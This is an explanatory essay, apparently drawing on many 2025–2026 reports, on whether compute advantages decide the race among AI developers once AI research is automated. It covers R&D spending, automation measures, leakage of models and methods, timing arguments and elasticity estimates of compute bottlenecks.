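# Whether the AI developer with the most compute wins once AI research is automated

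## What the race is about and what compute does in it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They need very large numbers of specialized chips, and researchers who find ways to get more out of those chips. The hardware a developer can use is called compute, and people measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or money spent. Until recently, compute and research talent were separate assets, and a company could have plenty of one and little of the other. They are becoming less separate because AI systems, which run on the same chips that train the models, now do a growing part of AI research.

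In the simplest case, two developers have equally good software and have both fully automated their research, so that it needs no human work. Developer A has 200,000 chips and developer B has 100,000. A can run twice as many AI researchers and experiments, and train a model with twice the compute. Does that mean A wins the race?

Whether the developer with the most compute wins depends a good deal on what winning means. In the weakest sense, it means being the first to reach some capability, such as a model that can run a month-long engineering project unsupervised. If developer A has software as good as its rival's and twice as many chips, it should get there first, but its lead could be three weeks or three years.

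A much stronger claim is that the lead keeps growing. If developers A and B improve at the same percentage rate, A reaches every milestone the same number of months before B. For that gap to widen, A has to keep improving faster than B. This could happen if better models are better at AI research and so build still better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without growth in other inputs, though it seems to be strengthening.

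A technical lead does not guarantee lasting control of the market. The research organization Epoch AI found in its review of 2025 that the best open models (which anyone can download) able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Epoch AI inferred that a company would struggle to hold a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. It has to keep building better models or sell something else, such as integration with its customers' other software. So a forecast that A reaches a given capability first can be right even if A's investors lose their money.

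### Three uses for the same chips

Research at an AI developer uses compute in three ways. Training compute goes into a model's final training run, which produces the version customers use. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, including through smaller trial training runs. Research inference compute runs the AI systems that do research ("inference" means running a trained model).

A single improvement involves all three uses of compute. An AI agent uses inference to read the results of earlier runs and propose a change to the training recipe. Trial runs then test whether the change helps, and whether it still helps as the model gets bigger. If so, the developer includes it in the next final run. The change raises algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method gets the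 same result with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the pace using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match its score at predicting text by a factor of 700. That is an average of about 2.5-fold a year, or a halving every nine months. As a first, very rough estimate, doubling the size of A's training run therefore helps A about as much as nine months of algorithmic progress helps B. This figure should not be read as a forecast of A's lead. GPT-2 is a small, old model, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller accounting would look at what models can do in practice and at how the gains depend on scale.

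The three uses compete because a chip running an AI researcher cannot also be running that researcher's experiment. B could run so many AI researchers that it has few chips left to test their ideas, or so few that it tests mediocre ideas very thoroughly. Human researchers did not create the same tradeoff, because they are paid salaries and do not occupy chips. Once research is fully automated, the size of the research staff also depends on how a developer divides its chips, which is the main reason a compute advantage might matter more after automation than before it.

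Chips can move between uses within days, as they did at OpenAI in August 2026. On August 7 the company tightened security restrictions on work with Astra, its most capable model, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

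Developers also need chips to serve paying customers. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on compute for research and development (R&D) at about $9 billion. It also reports that the company committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for 2026, about triple its 2025 budget. These figures imply that R&D took a little over half of the 2025 total and customers took most of the rest. Developers cannot always shift that customer share to research. Some of it sits with cloud partners that serve the models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that a developer may lack the operational control to reassign it.

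Better software can ease this constraint a little. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote much of the low-level code that runs on the chips, and that this, together with related improvements, cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. With that saving, a company can serve 25% more output on the same budget, or serve the same output and spend a fifth of the budget on something else.

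### What developers spend on each use

Final training runs get most of the public attention but account for a small part of spending on R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that they took about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. It based this on reports of the company's total compute expenses and its own estimates of what it cost to train the models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and training models that OpenAI never released, so the common shorthand "90% experiments" is only approximately right.

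Data from one company in one year is weak evidence. Denain and Wu (2026) added two more companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using the compute spending that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose when they went public in Hong Kong. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the size of its published models, the likely rental price of the chips and the share of the chips' capacity that training likely uses.

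| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending, and the split in actual operations probably differs. Experiments leave chips idle while people debug, wait or restart failed jobs, whereas a final run keeps them busy. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain because much of it depends on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%.

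The basic pattern still holds, and it could help either A or B. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, A's extra chips let it do a great deal more of that research. But B may not have to repeat it. As Denain and Wu point out, a competitor that learns the answer from the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. It might read a publication, hear a rumor or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distillation on a large scale, with more than 13 million exchanges extracted from Claude. A developer that avoids much of the research cost in this way is a fast follower. If the two Chinese companies are fast followers, they should spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to, but Z.ai does not clearly do so, and three data points are too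 few to settle the question.

The published split for 2024 has no separate entry for AI researchers, but by 2026 OpenAI was reporting on their use of compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company's July announcement of that model family, states that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. This figure is hard to use because OpenAI did not publish the share itself. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. OpenAI also cautions that such adoption figures do not measure research progress.

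OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so its own costs are presumably lower. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, says the company's chart of the median stayed near zero through February and climbed steeply from late July. He guesses that employees had gained access to Astra by then.

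### How much of the research AI systems already do

The case of A and B assumes that humans no longer do any of the work, and no developer claims to have reached that point. It is hard to judge how far away it is, partly because "automation" can be defined very broadly. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, uses the word for any use of AI that accelerates AI research, which would include a tool that completes lines of code.

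Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (the AI works with no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

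The rise is striking, but Anthropic used its own product, Claude, to rate Claude's work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. Even perfect ratings would not show how much the tasks matter, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without producing a quarter of the progress.

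In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition does not include a success rate. Of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in the research organization, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

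One widely reported example of such claims turned out to be more modest than it first appeared. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a vague prompt (post-training is the later stage of training that gives a model specific skills and behaviors). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* later added a clarification from an OpenAI employee that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted it and run the job. He still estimated that this would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, which is useful help but much less than inventing a training recipe. OpenAI also judged that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

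Estimates of how much faster people work with AI tools vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In its March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that staff labor sped up by about 1.55 times, but calls this a low-confidence guess. Staff surveys are a poor way to measure the gain. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk,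 because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and people answer such questions badly.

According to Anthropic, the work left for humans is mostly choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute. If that is right, chips are already becoming the larger part of an experiment's cost, well before full automation.

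The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's central finding that scores on AECI, a benchmark measure for Anthropic's models, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Benchmark scores can also rise faster because a developer has more chips. OpenAI's data are ambiguous in the same way, because experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 after a year in which available compute also grew significantly.

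Outsiders can learn little more about this for now, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He defended the redactions by saying that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

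## Three answers to the question of who wins

McCandlish's reason for the redactions was that other developers could use the information to go faster, which assumes that knowledge can close a gap between developers. People who study the race disagree about how far it can. Some think chips decide the outcome, because the developer with the most chips gets the most out of any idea. Others think ideas and finished models spread too easily for anyone to stay ahead for long. Still others think whoever automates research first will pull away before rivals have time to copy anything. Few people hold only one of these views, and some essays rely on two.

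### Compute decides

Until now, a developer with fewer chips could try to compensate by hiring better researchers. Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the nonprofit Forethought Research, suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than 100 people may be driving today's biggest AI innovations. If an AI system could do research at their level, its developer could run thousands or millions of copies. Recruiting could then no longer make up for a shortage of chips, because the developer with more chips would also have more researchers.

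In *Why America Wins*, an essay from around spring 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project argued in detail that compute decides who wins. The group had earlier published *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional account of how AI systems might take over AI research within a few years, written by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In that story, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Many readers thought this underestimated Chinese talent, companies and infrastructure. The group replied that "in the end, it all comes down to compute".

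One estimate put the United States' share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75%, China's at 15% and everyone else's at 10%, and projected that these shares would hold through 2027. Individual companies had much less. Google had about 15% of the world total, some of which it used for things other than AI. OpenAI had 5–10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1%. These are rough estimates of the situation at that time.

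The AI Futures Project argues that the outcome depends on how much compute is concentrated in a single project. If ten companies each have 5% of the world's compute, they have half of it between them, but none of them can run a project with more than 5%. This is why the group forecast that America would lead China by only a few months despite having five times as much compute. It imagined China merging two thirds of its chips into one national effort by 2027, which would give that effort 10% of world compute. The leading American company would have 15–20%, or only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

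The group considered these assumptions generous to China because in them the United States enforces its export controls poorly and leaves its chips divided among competing companies. It estimated that compute cost Chinese companies about 60% more than it would have without the controls.

China might still make up the difference with better algorithms, since it has more people and more science graduates. The group doubts this, partly because developers learn from each other's papers and products and hire away each other's staff, so neither country can keep a large lead in algorithms. If developers in both countries soon know the same techniques, hardware is the main difference left between them.

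The group also thinks that extra talent achieves little without extra chips. It modeled a case in which the research workforce grows 1,000-fold, every AI worker is as productive as the best human researchers, and compute stays the same. Progress becomes only 25 times faster, because the researchers need chips to test their ideas. By that standard, having two to four times as many talented people would hardly matter. However, the 25-fold estimate depends on the group's assumption about how much a shortage of experiments would slow research.

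Davidson values chips mainly because they can supply more top researchers, who are scarce, while in the AI Futures Project's model researchers become abundant and chips for experiments are scarce. A benefits in both cases, which strengthens the argument for compute. But A's advantage would be much smaller if a modest number of very good AI researchers could find large improvements through small experiments that use little compute, because B might then have all the chips it needed.

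The United States' advantage is not permanent. China cannot yet make the most advanced chips, partly because it lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built. The group thought that China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls is mediocre, and that strict enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s. China also has an advantage in energy. The claim that America wins therefore depends partly on when automation happens, and the group agrees that China will be in a strong position if the rapid phase of automated research comes in the 2030s instead of 2027–28.

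#### Why better algorithms may not help the smaller developer

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, is weaker evidence against all this than it first looked, because the company reportedly had a great deal of compute. DeepSeek appeared to have come close to the American frontier on a tiny budget. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for training the underlying model, but points out that this excludes the company's other research costs. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which would have cost around $1 billion.

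Amodei also explains why efficiency gains do not reduce the demand for chips. If a new method lets a developer get the same score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, the developer will usually still spend $10 million and get a higher score, because better models are so valuable. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since he was arguing for export controls that would hold back his company's Chinese competitors, but his reasoning applies equally to two American companies.

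Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) give a more general version in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They use "compute efficiency" for the relationship between the money a developer spends on training compute and the performance it gets. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the same spending produces higher performance, which they call the performance effect. This raises the performance available to everyone, but the developers who spend the most still get the best models and so tend to discover new capabilities first.

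Suppose a certain capability costs $800 million to train today and the cost halves every year. If developer A spends $400 million on each training run and developer B spends $100 million, A gets the capability after one year and B gets it after three. By then, A can train a model that would have cost $3.2 billion at the start. B will stay two years behind as long as neither budget changes.

The advantage can be especially valuable when a small increase in compute produces a qualitatively new ability. According to Pilz and colleagues, large investors are then likely to be the only ones able to use that ability for a while, which may give them a temporary monopoly.

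Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at the same problem from the smaller developer's side. A new method helps a smaller developer catch up only if it helps that developer more than its larger rivals. If everyone's chips become three times as useful, a tenfold gap in compute is still a tenfold gap. Some methods put the smaller developer further behind. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives larger efficiency gains in larger training runs, so developers with more compute benefit more from it. Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It adds that as AI systems do more research, companies with more chips could run more of the best systems, and the gap in capabilities could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

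B might still discover something so good that it makes current methods obsolete. *Capital and industry*, a piece on the online forum LessWrong, argues that B would probably still lose, because the large companies could apply the discovery to their existing chips faster than B could build comparable data centers. Sites serving a single AI company are approaching 5 gigawatts of power, at a cost of about $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing hardware. An inventor without that much money would need to keep the discovery secret long enough to raise the funds.

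The model of Pilz and colleagues assumes, for simplicity, that every developer's spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Relaxing the first two assumptions widens the large developers' lead, because they have historically increased their spending faster and can keep their best methods private. In the extended version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. They add in a footnote that if AI became good enough at research, the leaders could deploy more and more automated workers to raise their own efficiency further.

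The assumption that developers can use only their own models is the most questionable for this race, because the leading companies sell access to theirs.

### Leads leak

Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, uses that fact to question whether self-improving AI would protect a leader at all. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival then takes GPT-8 and uses it to train GPT-9. The rival now has the best model and has spent far less on research, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown that OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

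The argument requires GPT-8 to be good enough to do AI research and OpenAI to let rivals use it. A rival that buys access then gets the ability to do research without repeating the work that produced the model. If the model runs on OpenAI's servers, the rival does not need its own chips for research inference, but it does need chips for experiments and for the final training run of GPT-9.

Denain and Wu found that most R&D compute goes to work other than final training runs, so the follower could save a large amount of compute. It could then use those savings for a bigger training run.

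It is less clear why the follower would get to GPT-9 first. OpenAI also has GPT-8, has had it longer and knows how it was made. The follower would overtake only if OpenAI were slower to use its own model, perhaps because it was busy serving customers or spending longer on safety tests, or if the follower's savings outweighed OpenAI's earlier start. Whitfill's example shows how a leader could pay for its rivals' progress, but showing that the rivals would win requires further assumptions.

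This claim is stronger than the usual worry about distillation, which mostly teaches B's model to do what A's can already do. Epoch AI therefore treats distillation and the copying of methods mainly as ways to catch up, although catching up puts a developer in a better position to overtake. In Whitfill's example, B uses A's model to do research, which can produce new discoveries.

#### How a leader might protect itself

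People who replied to Whitfill suggested that the leader could keep its best model to itself. OpenAI might use GPT-8 internally and sell a much weaker general model, a model that is very capable in one narrow area, or products that GPT-8 had helped to make. Buying software written by GPT-8 would not let a customer use GPT-8 for AI research.

OpenAI could also sell access to GPT-8 but limit how much each customer can use it. If automated research takes an enormous amount of inference, a limit that hardly affects an ordinary business could make it impossible to run an automated research lab on GPT-8. A rival could try to get around the limit by opening many accounts, so it would work only if OpenAI could tell which accounts were controlled by the same rival.

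Neither measure would help if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief needs to run the model. One person who replied to Whitfill thought such a theft likely. The thief would have an unrestricted copy of GPT-8 but would have to supply all the chips to run it.

Developers already face a milder version of this problem. OpenAI has claimed that DeepSeek trained models on OpenAI's outputs, and OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors cannot train on it.

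A developer that holds back its best model gives up revenue that would help it buy chips. Holding the model back also delays a follower but may not stop it. If OpenAI sells GPT-7 while it uses GPT-8, a rival can still skip the cost of developing GPT-7. The protection depends on how far the models a developer sells lag behind the ones it uses.

A company's methods can spread to rivals even when its models do not. The AI Futures Project says researchers can learn about a rival's system by talking to it, reading its documentation or questioning a new colleague who used to work on it. The group thinks this explains why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Governments could impose much stricter security, but the group expects many researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base without phones. Full automation might change that, because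 a company with few human researchers has fewer people who can leave, talk or object to the rules.

#### When catching up is enough

A follower that never overtakes the leader may still do well. In the invented example, B got the capability for $100 million, two years after A got it for $400 million. Pilz and colleagues call this fall in the cost of a given level of performance the access effect. The same improvement in *f* also produces the performance effect, which is the rise in performance at fixed spending.

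The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues report that training a system to classify images in the ImageNet dataset with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Whether this is good enough for B depends on what customers want. Computers could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so there was little left to gain from a better system. Once A reaches a ceiling like that, its extra compute stops helping while B continues to catch up. Something similar can happen without a hard ceiling if each increase in compute brings a much smaller improvement than the one before.

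In other markets, a small advantage is worth a lot. A trading firm can profit from being slightly faster than its competitors, and a slightly better legal argument can win a case. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep dominating in these markets. They also point out that a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its model into software that people already use. AI research might resemble either digit recognition or trading. If a slightly better AI researcher finds improvements that a slightly worse one would miss, a developer that only catches up to last year's model will not be able to compete with the leader.

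History seems to favor the followers. The essay accompanying *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, gives the examples of Britain's machinery monopoly and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which eroded through diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. The report describes the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would follow the same pattern. Rivals would invest and imitate, and the main uncertainty would be how quickly they caught up. That speed could decide the outcome, because rivals who need ten years to catch up would be too late if the race ended in two.

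### Timing decides

Amodei briefly argues for the advantage of moving first. Because AI systems can eventually help build smarter AI systems, he writes, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though he says it is unclear whether that advantage would last. In his essay, the lead comes from chips, because American companies can get millions of them and China may not be able to. Automated AI research could then make this lead in compute last longer.

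*AI 2027* shows how this might work through a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds models that are especially good at AI research and uses them to improve its algorithms. With Agent-1, its algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. With Agent-2, it is three times as fast. OpenBrain then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because other things besides programming limit research and additional programming brings diminishing returns.

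Suppose OpenBrain is six months ahead and its pace of research triples. In those six months, it does 18 months of research at its old pace. A competitor that triples its own pace six months later is still only six months behind, but at any given moment OpenBrain's models are much further ahead of the competitor's than they were before the speedup. The outcome depends on whether OpenBrain can do something during those six months that the competitor cannot undo.

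Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks the developer with the most compute could win. He explains his views in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* and says the rest of the team may not share them. In the scenario, the leading companies are a year or two ahead of the best open models, and the period of very rapid progress also lasts a year or two. By the time the leaders have passed human ability, the open models are only somewhat better than the best models of 2025, so they cannot act as a check on the leaders.

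Alexander also expects companies to release few new models during this period, because they would rather use their chips to speed up their own research. If he is right, GPT-8 won't be released in time to help the follower in Whitfill's example, which would have to steal the weights or do the research itself.

In the most extreme case, a three-month lead could be enough to win. Alexander compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to nuclear weapons in a world where only one country has them. The first country to get it would have a strong incentive to use the advantage right away, and the country about to come second would have a strong incentive to prevent that, perhaps by attacking data centers. A short lead would decide the contest only if the leader was willing and able to use it, and the lead might also provoke a response that destroyed it.

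#### Whether gains can compound on the same chips

All of this requires research to keep speeding up without a matching increase in chips. Alexander says about half of the progress in scaling AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms. He accepts that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, which limits how much faster they can go. But he thinks smarter researchers would find many small ways to use the same compute better, and that thinking faster would help somewhat even without more chips. The small gains would build on each other and lead to superintelligence in about a year.

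Part of his evidence is a survey in which the team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants and the same amount of compute. Most said somewhat faster. They were guessing about a situation none of them had experienced. Their answers suggest that a shortage of chips would not stop progress completely, but cannot show whether the gains would keep compounding.

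Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes more cautiously that a software-driven intelligence explosion is plausible, meaning that after full automation, software improvements alone could make AI progress faster and faster, even with a fixed stock of hardware. One reason it gives is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so experiments could become less of an obstacle over time.

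#### Whether an early start can beat more chips

Suppose developer B has half as many chips as developer A but automates AI research first, and its pace of algorithmic progress triples while A's stays the same. If the training compute needed for a given result normally halves every nine months, B makes up for its smaller training runs in about four and a half months. For B to overtake A, its head start must be longer than that, A must not copy its methods in the meantime, and half of A's chips must be enough to triple the pace. Once A automates too, its larger stock of chips becomes an advantage again.

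The best-known versions of the timing argument combine an early start with a compute advantage. OpenBrain has the earliest automated researchers, but it is also building the biggest data centers in the world, so the story cannot show which advantage matters more. *Why America Wins* makes clear that the AI Futures Project believes compute decides who wins. The temporary lead Amodei describes also starts with chips. Both treat an early start mainly as a way to make a compute advantage more valuable.

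Sytsma studies early leads more generally, using a model of two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, its adoption, hardware and, in some versions, capital. He ran thousands of simulations with very different assumptions. In some, technology spreads or investment is slow to adjust, and the economies converge. In others, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest early lead grows into extreme economic dominance.

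An intelligence explosion can produce this result in Sytsma's model, but so can more ordinary processes. A leader that deploys its technology widely can learn from how people use it, improve it, and invest the profits in more hardware. An early software advantage may therefore become a compute advantage, since B could buy the chips it lacked if it reached the market first and earned enough.

Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. Early action can delay or prevent leads that come from deployment and investment, but leads driven by an intelligence explosion generally resist intervention once established. The model assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labor, and it leaves out misuse and loss of control. It also describes economies, which can change their trade and investment policies in ways that a single company cannot. Sytsma presents the results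 as showing how leads can behave under idealized conditions, not as forecasts.

### Where the answers part

Four disagreements explain most of the difference between these views:

- What limits research. If experiments are the main bottleneck, a developer that automates early will have many AI researchers waiting for chips, and A's larger stock will be hard to beat. If the bottleneck is the number or quality of researchers, early automation could bring a much bigger jump. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labor, which describes how easily one can replace the other.

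- How strong the feedback is. Each improvement in AI makes the next one easier to find, but the easiest improvements also get used up. If the first effect is stronger, research on a fixed stock of chips speeds up and a few months can matter a great deal. If the second is stronger, research slows down unless developers keep adding chips, and an early start is worth less.

- How much leaks, and in which direction. If methods spread equally among all developers, everyone has similar software and the one with the most chips benefits. If B learns much more from A than A learns from B, B can stay close with less compute. Very little leakage during a short period of rapid progress would favor whoever started first. The timing matters as well, because a method that takes a year to spread may be useless to B in a race that lasts six months.

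- How compute is distributed. B could plausibly overcome a twofold disadvantage with a good idea or a head start of a few months, but a tenfold disadvantage is much harder to overcome. It also matters whether the chips belong to one project and whether B can get more of them. An investor with enough money, or a government that merged several companies, could change the ranking without any advance in AI.

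## Whether automated research is limited by experiments or by researchers

Suppose developer B automates its research before A does. It now has a thousand times as much research labor as before, but no extra chips for experiments. How much faster its research goes depends on how well AI researchers can make up for the missing experiments. Economists have a formula for this kind of question, which they mostly use for factories, where the two inputs are workers and machines. For AI research it reads:

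Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute, and L is research labor by people or AI systems. All three are multiples of today's level, so K = 1 means the compute a developer now has for experiments. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other.

Most papers report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer minimizing its costs will use about 2% more compute per researcher. Economists call this production function the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function because σ stays the same whatever the ratio of compute to researchers.

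When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research speed has an upper limit. Tom Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks toward zero and the labor term drops out of the formula, leaving α^(1/ρ) × K. With equal weights and K = 1, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

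Research would approach this ceiling slowly. Ten times the labor gives 2.8 times the pace, a thousand times gives about 10, and 100,000 times gives about 20. The ceiling itself is very sensitive to ρ:

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Maximum speed-up with experimental compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
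| 0 | 1 | no limit |

The ceiling also depends a good deal on the weight given to compute, which Davidson treats as a side issue and assumes to be one half. At ρ = −0.2, a weight of 0.3 would raise the ceiling to about 410, and a weight of 0.7 would lower it to 6.

Epoch AI used the formula to argue that a software-driven intelligence explosion would soon stall. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it gave an example from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. Davidson estimates that this value would limit research to about six times its present speed.

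### What developers' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu looked for an estimate in the behavior of AI companies themselves. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily stand in for researchers, companies should respond by using a lot more compute per researcher. If it cannot, the ratio should change much less. On the assumption that each company gets its research done as cheaply as possible, the CES formula gives

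ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line relating the two logarithms is the elasticity.

Their panel has 27 observations, each for one company in one year. It covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, and training compute and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. For wages, they used financial statements where they could, and otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports. They had no direct data on research compute. A press report had put the ratio of OpenAI's spending on research compute to its spending on training compute at 1 to 3 in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

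The estimated elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method. With an elasticity that high, a shortage of chips would slow automated research but would not cap it.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments to improve them. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, which depends on research compute divided by the compute used in frontier training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative in this model, but the standard error is 0.18 or 0.42, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

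The results differ because a unit of compute got cheaper while a frontier experiment got more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. When compute is priced per unit, its share of spending grew as it got cheaper, which means companies were substituting it for researchers. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

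Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result. The second depends heavily on the 1-to-3 ratio. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes, as they concede in a footnote, so the estimate has to come from changes in staff size. The second regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, partly because training compute is on one side of the equation and a fixed third of it is on the other.

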